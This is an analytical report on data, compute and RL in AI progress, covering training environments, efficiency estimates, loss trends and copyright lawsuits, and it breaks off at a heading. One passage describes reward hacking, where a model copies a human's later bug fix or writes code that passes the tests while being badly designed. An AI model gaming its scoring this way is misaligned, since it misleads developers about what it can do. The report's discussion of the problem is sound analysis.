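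Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports more optimistic results. As the company trained its Muse Spark model with more RL, scores rose by roughly equal amounts each time the number of training steps doubled, and showed no sign of leveling off. Success rates cannot exceed 100%, so these gains must eventually shrink. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, a model trained only on mathematics kept improving in the same steady way as compute nearly doubled, while one trained on mathematics and code began to level off.

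Meta also changed more than compute in its next models. According to Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*, Meta told users of Muse Spark 1.2 that it had greatly increased training compute on coding tasks and widened the variety of environments. As with pretraining, the two inputs grew together, so outsiders cannot tell how much the compute would have achieved alone.

### Do skills learned by RL carry over to other tasks?

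A shortage of legal and accounting tasks would hardly matter if practice in mathematics also taught a model law or accounting. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* tested whether training on mathematics improves other skills, using two open models, Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters and Gemma 3 with 12 billion. After training on the same 48,000 mathematics problems, both models got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming but did not lead to general improvement.

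The researchers then compared how Qwen solved 240 questions before and after RL, with 16 attempts each. The average number of different methods it used per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. They argue that RL strengthens methods that work on the training tasks, so performance on another task improves if it calls for the same methods and drops if it needs one that training has suppressed.

What looks like a new skill may partly be an old one that the model now uses more often. On competition mathematics, the trained models usually solved more problems at the first attempt but fewer within 1,024 attempts. On BoxNet, however, a puzzle that Qwen rarely solved before RL, its success rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9% at the first attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024. After RL, 12.7% of Qwen's answers used a method that had not appeared in its 16 earlier attempts at the same question, although more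 attempts might have produced it.

These were small models trained on a narrow range of tasks, and frontier laboratories train on a much wider range. Meta says that Muse Spark improved steadily on tasks it had not seen in training. But a task can be new to a model and still closely resemble its training tasks, as the held-out mathematics problems did in the 61% result. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to create but carry over less well to other abilities. The evidence that training carries over between similar tasks is much stronger than the evidence that it carries over between professions.

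### Varied tasks, reliable scoring and records of work

Because training on one kind of work carries over only partly to others, developers need environments for many kinds. Barber and Denain found that demand for environments was spreading from mathematics and code to office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. A typical environment might be a copy of a spreadsheet program in which the model has to build a table of revenue by region. A scoring program then compares the table with a correct one.

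Scoring is hard to get right because models find ways to earn points without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model asked to fix a bug may look through the project's later history and copy the human programmer's fix. Even without cheating, a model can write a solution that passes every test but is badly designed. Interviewees named resistance to reward hacking as the most important mark of quality, and one said it takes "many many iterations" to achieve.

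Adding processors can't easily fix a faulty score, and may make the model better at exploiting it. The people who build tasks also need supervision. One founder of a company that builds training environments said experts were easier to find than to manage, and a researcher worried about contractors who pass off AI-written work as their own.

Records of how experts work are scarcer than their finished products. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* contrasts programming with science. Programmers publish their discussions, corrections and successive versions, and their public projects accept some 500 million sets of changes a year. A scientific paper reports the result but leaves out most of the failed experiments and arguments that led to it. Many scientific claims also have to be tested in a laboratory, whereas a proof can be checked by computer.

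A small amount of expert work can sometimes be enough to train an accurate model. *大模型竞争进入下半场* (姚, 2026) describes a project by the data company Snorkel AI and a New York cancer hospital to identify patients with a certain type of tumour. Specialists wrote eight rules for classifying medical records, then refined them against 3,200 records experts had labelled by hand. The resulting model was 93% accurate. The method applied the specialists' judgement at a larger scale, but it still depended on that judgement and on access to real records.

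### What developers pay for expert work and environments

Barber and Denain collected typical prices, taking their figure for website copies from the research firm SemiAnalysis. SemiAnalysis also reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds of these copies and that more than 35 companies sell RL environments.

| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task with its scoring method | $200–$2,000 |
| One unusually complex software task | Up to $20,000 |
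| Copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| Detailed copy of a product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Exclusive rights | 4–5 times the ordinary price |

In September 2025 the news site The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. At the prices in the table, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million ordinary tasks.

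Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates the cost of the compute needed to use an RL task. If a model makes 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens, one training run costs $480 per task. If the developer uses the task in five runs, the total is $2,400. Mechanize concludes that developers should pay well for good tasks, because a bad one wastes the compute spent on it. The company sells environments, so it has an interest in this conclusion, and $15 is probably more than a developer pays to run its own model. But the argument also holds at lower prices. On these figures, a task costs about as much as the compute to use it, and each has little value without the other.

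The best figures for spending on experts come from Mercor, which recruits lawyers, doctors and other specialists to write and grade training material. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) relays a report, based on a financial document, that Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. About 91% came from companies that build AI models, and Mercor pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors. If that share is the same for all customers, AI developers paid Mercor's experts about $370 million in six months. In November, Mercor's chief executive announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) that the company had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion.

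These sums are growing quickly but remain far below spending on compute. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI alone would spend around $19 billion on R&D compute in 2026. But low spending on data does not prove that data is plentiful. If the obstacle is managing experts and checking their work, a lab may be unable to spend more without getting worse tasks.

### Depue: automation can go only as fast as data collection

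In July 2026 the AI researcher Will Depue argued in *A Stargate for Data* that data is replacing processors as the scarce resource in AI. The web, in his view, was a one-time supply, built up over decades by people who were not trying to train AI, and developers have nearly used it up for pretraining. Reinforcement learning brought some relief because it could use the mathematics and programming problems that people had put online, but the hard ones are running out too.

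Depue expects that pretraining and RL, with only modest improvements, can teach a model most economically valuable work if the right data exists. Models are better at software engineering than at accounting, law or many medical tasks because AI developers have much better data for it. The missing knowledge is in private files, undocumented routines and people's heads, and even a perfectly efficient learner can't learn what nobody has recorded. He concludes that automation will be "directly rate-limited" by the collection of data about the economy.

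He expects additional data to become more valuable as models improve. A model that handles 99% of a job still needs a person working alongside it, so data that teaches the last 1% can be worth more than all the earlier data. He estimates that developers pay outside suppliers about $7 billion a year, without giving a source, and predicts that this will exceed $100 billion by 2030. Spending would have to almost double every year to reach that level.

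The weakest premise is that models will keep needing as much data per skill as they do now. Depue calls progress on data efficiency slow and unpredictable, and leaves his full case for a later essay. The pace of automation depends on how much work developers can record and how much of it a model needs to learn a job. If a model needs a tenth as much, the same recordings can automate ten times as many jobs. In small experiments, the methods in the previous section have already reduced the data needed several-fold.

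His point about unrecorded knowledge is stronger, but it supports a narrower conclusion. A model must get information about each job from somewhere, but it may need far less data than he wants to collect. A new employee learns a firm's unwritten rules in a few months. One reader of the essay suggested that models could do the same by learning on the job inside the company that owns the data. The laboratory would then never need to collect it.

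The difference between software and other professions also has two possible explanations. Software has more data, but it is also unusually easy to check, since a computer can run and test a program within seconds. If easy checking explains most of the difference, collecting more legal documents would help less than Depue expects, and better ways to score legal work would help more.

He also expects private data to make rival models less alike. So far, suppliers often counteract this by selling to several rivals. Mercor serves OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that the company also wants Chinese developers as customers. Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much, so a laboratory will probably buy them only for its most important tasks.

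### Forethought: data slows progress but does not stop it accelerating

Forethought agrees with Depue about present methods but doubts that AI will keep using them. It considers a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research and design better AI systems, which then speed up the research further without needing many more processors. That research could produce a learning method that needs as little data as a person does, and then nobody would have to record millions of examples of every job.

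Forethought identifies two ways in which data would slow this process. The first is that little would be written about new AI methods. Today's models understand current methods because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about them. A method that an AI has just invented has no such literature, so a model that needs many examples to learn may understand its own inventions poorly. AI systems could write the missing material, but that would take time and compute.

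The second is that they would run out of better examples to copy. Developers now improve data by recording experts and imitating software that people have built. Once AI is better than the experts, it must create better examples itself, for instance by thinking about a problem for a long time and training on the result. Scoring can still work then, because a person or program can often recognise a solution that neither could have found.

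Forethought argues that both problems slow every step by about the same proportion. In its example, the first big step in AI ability would take four months without data problems, and the second would take one. If data problems make each step take 50% longer, the first takes six months and the second takes one and a half, so the second is still four times as fast.

This conclusion depends on the slowdown staying constant. Suppose that without the slowdown each step would take a fraction q of the time of the one before, and that the slowdown grows by a factor g at every step. Each step then takes g × q times as long as the last, and progress stops accelerating once g reaches 1/q. With Forethought's numbers, q is one quarter, so the slowdown would have to quadruple at every step to stop the acceleration. If the steps would instead take four months and then three, a slowdown that grew by a third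 each time would be enough. It could grow like this if checking results becomes harder as the research advances. Forethought's case is therefore convincing only if progress would accelerate strongly without any data problems.

The premise that AI can reach the starting point is even weaker. Forethought concedes that data might significantly delay the automation of AI research, because there are few records of skills such as judging which experiment is worth running. If skills learned through RL carried over broadly to other tasks, practice on programming and mathematics might teach that judgement. The Qwen and Gemma results give little reason to rely on this, so developers may have to build environments for most parts of AI research. Unlike work in medicine or banking, this research takes place in the developers' own offices, so they can record it without anyone else's permission.

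One reader of Forethought's essay argued that good research judgement may itself require learning from few examples, because it has to keep up with a changing field. AI would then need an efficient learning method before it could discover one. Forethought answers that AI can make up for poor learning with speed, wide knowledge and thousands of copies. This is plausible but untested at the level Forethought has in mind.

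The size of the improvement still needed is another reason for doubt. Forethought estimates that matching people's data efficiency would take at least a 100,000-fold reduction in data, while the best savings in the previous section were perhaps tenfold. Forethought acknowledges that nobody knows how much the data efficiency of language models has improved over time. Human learning shows that far greater efficiency is possible, but we can't infer from it how soon AI could reach it.

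Forethought is more convincing when it distinguishes a trained model from the method that trained it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the program AlphaZero learned both games with the same method. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was made for text but also works for images and sound. So poor transfer of skills learned through RL isn't evidence that a new learning method would work only in AI research. But AlphaZero could play as many practice games as it needed, and Transformers need enormous datasets in each new field. These examples show that a method can be general, but not that a general method can work with little data.

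Even an efficient learner would need some record of each job. Forethought calculates that 1,000 people in an occupation could provide over 300 years of experience by recording their screens and surroundings for four months. At the $150 an hour that OpenAI reportedly paid its bankers, this would cost about $100 million. Covering a thousand occupations at that rate would cost $100 billion, about what Depue expects developers to spend in 2030, although paying people to record their ordinary work should cost much less.

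## How much past progress came from data rather than compute?

Depue and Forethought disagree about how much data future models will need. Past models offer only a partial test because developers improved data, model designs and computing power at the same time. In the most direct comparison so far, better data cut the compute needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12 between 2019 and 2025, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7.

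### Comparing an old recipe with a new one

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured progress from better methods separately from progress from faster computers. They divided the compute an old model used to reach a certain score by the compute a newer method needed to reach the same score. Their old model was AlexNet, a 2012 network that recognises objects in photographs. By 2019, developers could match its score with 44 times less compute. Over the same period, Moore's law would have made hardware only 11 times more efficient.

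Newer language models differ from older ones in both training text and method, so a fair test has to vary the two separately. Suppose an old recipe (the model design, optimizer and training settings) needs 10^19 FLOP on old text to reach a certain score. On new text it needs 10^18, so the new text cuts the compute needed by a factor of 10. A new recipe on the old text needs 2.5 × 10^18, so the new recipe cuts it by a factor of 4. If the new recipe on the new text needs 2.5 × 10^17, the two gains multiply to 40 and neither depends on the other. If it needs more than that, the gains overlap.

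### Data against model design, 2019 to 2025

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ran this kind of test. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took an open model recipe and a public text collection, then trained models on combinations of the two with compute budgets of up to 10^19 FLOP. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, a fully open model.

They compared the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. They could not use loss, because a model has an advantage on text that resembles its own training data.

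| Source of the gain | Compute saved, 2019–2025 | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Better data | 12.0× | 1.5× |
| Better model recipe | 3.7× | 1.2× |
| Both, if the gains multiply | 44× | 1.9× |

The gains from better datasets and better recipes were mostly independent. A statistical model in which each dataset and each recipe adds a fixed number of points explained 88% of the variation in scores. The other 12% includes noise and any interaction between the two. A developer could therefore get most of the benefit of better text without redesigning its model.

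The big change in the data was how developers chose pages. The 2019 collection, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Newer collections such as UltraFineWeb (2025) start from scrapes of the whole web, and a trained classifier picks the pages most likely to improve a model.

### Would the split be the same in large runs?

Patel and Han's largest runs used about a quarter of the compute needed to train nanochat, the $100 chatbot, and about a fifty-millionth of what xAI used for Grok 4. They warn that their test probably undervalues model improvements. As runs get bigger, memory runs out and the signals that adjust the parameters can explode or vanish. Much model research has gone into preventing these failures, and its benefits show up little in small runs that would have worked without it.

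They also suspect that filtering matters less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from both good and poor text. The experiments by Mohri and colleagues support this.

Some evidence suggests that the gain from filtering lasts beyond the smallest runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison of web datasets by the developers of DCLM, a filtered collection from 2024. The developers claimed a tenfold gain for their own dataset in runs of 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP, up to a thousand times larger than Patel and Han's. Most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another, so much of the improvement seems to have come from recent filtering methods.

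Patel and Han's test also gives little evidence about the effect of data quantity. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^19 FLOP needs about 6 billion tokens. OpenWebText, the 2019 collection, can supply that without repetition, but a large run would exhaust it. On the refit of DeepMind's loss formula, the lowest possible loss with 9 billion unique tokens is about 1.99, even if repeating them makes them worth 16 times as many. Chinchilla's loss is 1.974. If the formula holds that far, no amount of compute would have produced a model as good as Chinchilla from OpenWebText. At that scale, having more text is worth much more than a factor of 12.

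### How fast has efficiency improved overall?

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the gain across the whole field, including closed models. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into a single capability number for each model. They then assumed that capability rises steadily with the logarithm of training compute:

capability = k × ln(C) + b

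C is training compute, k sets how much capability extra compute brings, and b measures the quality of the recipe. To estimate k, they used three families of Meta's Llama models, because models within a family share a recipe and differ mainly in compute. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of:

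e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

This figure is very uncertain because it depends heavily on k. The Llama 2 family alone gives a factor of 4, the Llama 3.1 family gives 20, and the full range is 1 to 50. Mertens and colleagues found a 50-fold saving over about two and a half years, or roughly fivefold a year, which gives some support to the central figure.

Ho and colleagues count data as part of the recipe, so their sixfold gain includes better text. Their figure is much larger than the 1.9 times a year in Patel and Han's runs, partly because it covers post-training. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth as much as ten times more pretraining compute. The sixfold figure also reflects private data and methods, which Patel and Han could not test.

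### Gains that appear only with more compute

These estimates usually assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that efficiency improved 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023 and found little sign that methods had changed how steeply performance rises with scale.

Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce that gain in small experiments and found less than a hundredth of it. They changed one part of a small Transformer at a time, and most changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, all the improvements they tested, including the move from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, reduced it by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying their separate effects.

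Most of the missing gain may come from methods that help more as compute grows. In experiments with LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes, the Transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one. If that trend holds up to a 2023 compute budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the saving would be about 350 times. A better balance between model size and data, as in Chinchilla, multiplies the saving by 3.7, and the other changes bring the total to about 3,360 times. This total is a long extrapolation from models with fewer than 30 million parameters, and it depends heavily on the measured slopes.

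This result also helps explain why model improvements did so poorly in Patel and Han's comparison. Their oldest recipe, GPT-2, was already a Transformer, so the comparison leaves out the largest gain that Gundlach and colleagues found. A comparison starting in 2012 would attribute far more of the progress to model design.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) shows how far this dependence could go with a deliberately extreme formula:

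capability = min(A, T) × T

A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If both are 10, capability is 100. Doubling A alone changes nothing, doubling T alone raises capability to 200, and doubling both raises it to 400. Compute's share of the gain then has no unique value, because the last 200 points required doubling both. The paper also suggests that developers may have found methods suited to large runs because they were planning large runs. With a fixed amount of compute, they might have found different methods.

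Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, says several works, including Epoch AI's essay *The least understood driver of AI progress*, treat this dependence on scale as a reason to doubt that AI could rapidly improve itself without more processors. He accepts the argument but expects the effect to be small. In his hypothetical example, a company trains one model with 10^25 FLOP and the next year's with 3 × 10^25. The old methods would have needed 10^26 to match the new model, so the new ones appear 3.3 times as efficient. Tested at the old budget of 10^25, they are 2.5 times as efficient. Most of the gain remains at the old budget because the methods are only a year apart. Growing compute could inflate the result much more in a comparison between the Transformer and a design from 2012.

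### How much credit does compute get?

Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows fivefold a year. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the combined gain is 30-fold. These gains multiply, so the fairest way to split them is in proportion to their logarithms, which makes compute's share ln 5/ln 30, or 47%. The table shows compute's share under the other estimates.

| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Share of progress from more compute |
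|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small pretraining runs | 1.9× | 72% |
| Gundlach and colleagues, mostly model design | 2.1× | 68% |
| Ho and colleagues, lowest | 1× | 100% |
| Ho and colleagues, central | 6× | 47% |
| Ho and colleagues, highest | 50× | 29% |

By Patel and Han's figures, compute accounts for 72% of pretraining progress, better data for 18% and better model recipes for 10%. Their title is therefore true of efficiency gains but not of pretraining progress as a whole. The percentages are rough because they combine savings measured in tiny runs with the growth of the largest runs.

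They also understate data's contribution. If compute grows fivefold a year, it grows about 15,600-fold in six years, and at 20 tokens per parameter a developer needs 125 times as many tokens to use it well. The 72% includes the benefit of that extra text, as the compute figures from Mertens and colleagues did.

*My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60% or 80% of overall progress to algorithms and the rest to training compute and spending on data. That share is a judgement rather than a measurement, and it is higher than the 53% that the central estimate from Ho and colleagues implies for algorithms and data combined.

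### What the published loss trends show

OpenAI and Anthropic have more direct evidence about their own models, and they published some of it in late 2026. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures for its earliest models, and 机器之心 reports the figures for OpenAI's later models and for Anthropic's. The two companies used different text, so only the trend within each company is meaningful.

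| Model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 |
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |

GPT-3.5 typically assigned the correct next token a probability of 37%, and GPT-6.2 Astra assigns it 47%. Cotra and Denain estimate that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. The loss of Anthropic's models also began to fall faster, but the change was smaller. It fell by about 0.018 a year from Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and, including unreleased models, by about 0.043 a year between April and November 2026.

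Better methods may explain much of OpenAI's sudden improvement. Pachocki writes that "a similar avalanche of fundamental pretraining advancements" could come as soon as 2027, which suggests he thinks the first avalanche came in 2026. But OpenAI may also have returned to larger pretraining runs. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, reported that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, and that researchers at Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more than either.

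Data could have played a part too. OpenAI measures loss on its own code, so training on more or better code might lower that loss quickly. Raschka cites the amount of code in the training mix as an example of the unglamorous work that still improves pretraining. Some of the acceleration may not be real. Mowshowitz notes that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact and that OpenAI admits its test set is small, though Mowshowitz doubts this explains the curve.

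### Claude models below 10^26 FLOP

Anthropic's disclosure that it trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 FLOP is stronger evidence that efficiency matters. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports co-founder Sam McCandlish's statement that outsiders usually overestimate the compute behind Claude. Some of these models used far less than 10^26 FLOP, including ones that advanced the frontier.

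Kaplan expects this to continue. According to 机器之心, he thinks that as research becomes more productive, a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single run. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10^26 FLOP as a threshold for safety obligations, so they could end up not covering some of the most capable models. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June 2026.

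The statement doesn't specify which models stayed below the threshold. In the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), backslashN interprets it as covering most of Anthropic's frontier models and notes that McCandlish later confirmed the figure includes RL. Vladimir Nesov replies that "most" Claude models could exclude the largest ones. He suspects that Mythos, Fable and probably Opus 5.5 used more than 10^26 FLOP, while several earlier Opus models used less.

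The difference matters because Mythos and Fable models account for much of the recent fall in Anthropic's loss. If Nesov is right, more compute may have contributed to that fall. However, Nesov also sees signs of better methods. Opus 5.5, which belongs to a smaller class of models, reached a loss of 0.243 in September, compared with 0.250 for Fable 5 in June. Nesov guesses that Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that methods introduced since then cut the compute needed by about a factor of three, so a similar model would now take about 10^26 FLOP.

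Better training text and a better optimizer both let a developer reach the same loss with less compute. So even if every Claude model had been trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, that would not show how much of the progress came from data.

### Why efficiency gains do not make compute unimportant

The 10^26 figure covers only the training of one model. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers also need it for experiments, synthetic data and RL. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes to track compute allocation, AI's share of research work and the oversight of AI agents.

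These uses compete for processors. Transformer cites estimates by Josh You of Epoch AI that OpenAI had about 500,000 processors at the start of 2025, and that training a model a hundred times larger than GPT-4 would have occupied about half of them for three months. By another estimate, running models for users already took 44% of OpenAI's compute. A shortage of processors can therefore lead a developer to train a smaller model, which may look like evidence that compute matters less.

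Grok 4 shows the risk of putting too much compute into a single training run. Ho and colleagues give it a capability score of 2.51, the same as OpenAI's o3 and below GPT-5's 2.65. Transformer reports a suspicion that xAI lacked the algorithmic improvements its rivals had gained through experiments.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of how experiments limit research:

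software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

If AI multiplies research labour by ten and compute stays the same, progress speeds up about 3.5 times. If compute also grows tenfold, progress speeds up ten times. These figures rest on assumed exponents, although Tadepalli says the main result does not depend on this exact equation. METR had attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI itself. Tadepalli argues that the company would have expanded its R&D compute to keep up with its more productive researchers, and that counting this expansion lowers AI's share to less than half.

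Developers also find better data through experiments. To choose between two filters, a team can train a small model on the output of each and compare the models' scores. Patel and Han relay the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that automated researchers could do much of this work, which might speed up improvements in data considerably. But each comparison needs its own training runs, so a laboratory with more compute can test more filters, mixtures and rewriting methods.

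## Who may use the data, and on what terms?

A laboratory can test filters and mixtures only on text it can obtain. The estimate of 100 trillion usable tokens on the indexed web includes text regardless of who owns it. Owners can sue developers for copying their work, block the programs that collect it, or keep it off the public web.

### Collecting a work, training on it and repeating it

Copyright law lets an author or publisher decide who may copy a work. A developer copies a book when downloading it and again when training a model on it, and the model may make another copy by repeating passages to a user. Courts often judge these steps separately, so a developer can win on training and still lose over how it got the book. The table shows where six leading cases stand.

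| Case | Latest main ruling | Acquisition | Training | Model and output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartz v. Anthropic (US) | June 2025, settlement approved July 2026 | Scanning bought books lawful, keeping pirated ones unlawful | Lawful | Not at issue |
| Kadrey v. Meta (US) | June 2025 | Downloading lawful, claim over sharing pirated files still open | Lawful on the evidence presented | No meaningful copying found |
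| Thomson Reuters v. Ross (US) | September 2026 | Not judged separately | Unlawful for a direct competitor | Not at issue |
| New York Times v. OpenAI (US) | None yet on fair use | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| GEMA v. OpenAI (Germany) | November 2025, under appeal | Not judged separately | Unlawful where the model memorises lyrics | Unlawful |
| Getty Images v. Stability AI (UK) | November 2025 | Not judged | Claim withdrawn | Model not an unlawful copy, minor trade mark infringement |

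Many more cases are on the way. In *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, Harfield (2026) counts eight new AI copyright suits in the United States that month.

### Why two judges allowed training on books

American developers rely on fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it the user copied, and the effect on the market for it.

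In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued over books Anthropic had collected to train Claude. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, a summary of the ruling, Judge William Alsup called training "quintessentially transformative" and compared it to an aspiring writer reading many books. The authors did not allege that Claude had given users any infringing text. Anthropic had also bought printed books, taken them apart and scanned them, which Alsup found fair because the company did not share the scans. But he ruled that it could not keep pirated books in a permanent library, even if it later trained on them or paid for legitimate copies.

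Anthropic downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites, according to IP Update's *Fair use or foul play?* (2025), and settled a copyright lawsuit over them for $1.5 billion. The Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports a payment of about $3,000 for each of some 482,000 books, and says authors and publishers had filed claims for 91% of them. The settlement covered far fewer than seven million books partly because the downloads included duplicates and only books with a timely copyright registration qualified. The judge rejected some authors' objection that the total was too small, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026). Anthropic had to destroy the pirated files but could keep its models.

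Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same California court also ruled that training was fair use, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, but for different reasons. Meta had downloaded books from pirate libraries to train its Llama models. Chhabria treated the downloading as part of the training, so the pirate source did not change the result. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* describes three ways he thought the authors suing Meta might have shown harm to their market.

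The thirteen authors who sued Meta could have claimed three kinds of harm. The first was that Llama might reproduce their books, but it could not output a meaningful amount of them. The second was the loss of fees for licensing their books as training data. Judges Chhabria and Alsup both rejected this argument, which is circular because a developer owes such a fee only if the law already requires permission. The third was that a model might produce so many competing books that readers buy fewer of the originals, even if none of the new books copies them. Chhabria considered this "market dilution" highly relevant, but the authors had hardly argued it. Alsup had refused to count it.

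Chhabria's ruling is a weak precedent for developers. He expected that companies "will generally need to pay copyright holders" and blamed Meta's victory on the authors' poor case, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Meta prevails on fair use in AI training in Kadrey v. Meta* (2025). The authors have since asked to appeal, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*. They are also pursuing a claim that Meta shared pirated books with other users while downloading them. Meta answered that any such sharing was "part-and-parcel" of a fair use, Van der Sar reports in *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense*.

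### When a model competes with its source

An AI developer lost the first American appeal on AI training, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal database whose editors write headnotes, which are short statements of the points of law in each court opinion. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to build a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from those opinions.

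Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, describes how Ross got its training data. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages labelled from "great" to "irrelevant". The contractor's writers based the questions on thousands of Westlaw headnotes, and the "great" passage was usually the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote. The lower court found that 2,243 headnotes were plainly the source of questions. The appeal court agreed that these headnotes were original enough for copyright, and that Ross had used them for much the same purpose as Westlaw while trying to replace it.

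Ross already had some ten million court opinions, which nobody owns. It lacked expert judgements about which passage answers which question, and Thomson Reuters owned a large collection of these in its headnotes. Copyright therefore restricted the quality of Ross's data, not the quantity. Thomson Reuters had meanwhile trained its own AI search tool on the headnotes.

The decision binds courts in only a few eastern states, and Ross's engine did not write new text, so a court could still rule differently on a general chatbot. The decision poses a greater risk to a developer that trains on a publisher's specialist material and then sells a tool to the specialists who use that material.

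### The New York Times v. OpenAI

The biggest American case combines about a dozen lawsuits by newspapers, other publishers and authors against OpenAI and Microsoft. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the parties asked Judge Sidney Stein in September to settle the fair-use question without a trial. He has accepted 56 briefs from outsiders. *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Kang, 2026) counts 29 supporting the plaintiffs, 19 supporting the defendants and eight supporting neither side.

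OpenAI argues that its models learn from articles and very rarely repeat them. Its expert found 24 word-for-word outputs in 20 million chats, or about one in 830,000, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). The figure comes from one side in a lawsuit, and it does not measure dilution, which can occur without any repeated text. Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case* reports that the US Justice Department also supports the developers, arguing that training on copyrighted text should not expose them to broad liability.

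The publishers reply that OpenAI copied whole articles without paying and built products that compete with them. They also deny that putting an article online implies permission to train on it, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026), and they object to retrieval, in which a chatbot looks up an article while answering a question. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, thinks training was probably fair but fetching pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not. A court that agreed would make it harder for chatbots to report the news but would not restrict training.

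The two sides disagree most about market dilution. The Association of American Publishers warns that a flood of AI-written books will reduce its members' revenue and make their books harder to find. Authors Alliance, which supports fair use, calls this "ordinary competition". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, adds that a romance novelist has never had the right to keep other romance novels off the market. That is true of traditional copyright, but no earlier competitor could copy every romance novel and then produce thousands more in a day, so the publishers have a reasonable case that a rule written for human competitors is poorly suited to AI.

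Rijo reports that the publishers are asserting rights in 10.8 million works. American law sets damages of at least $750 for each work infringed, which would total $8.1 billion. At the rate in the Anthropic settlement, the total would be about $32 billion. A court could reduce either figure sharply by counting an entire newspaper issue as one work.

### Does a model contain the works it learned from?

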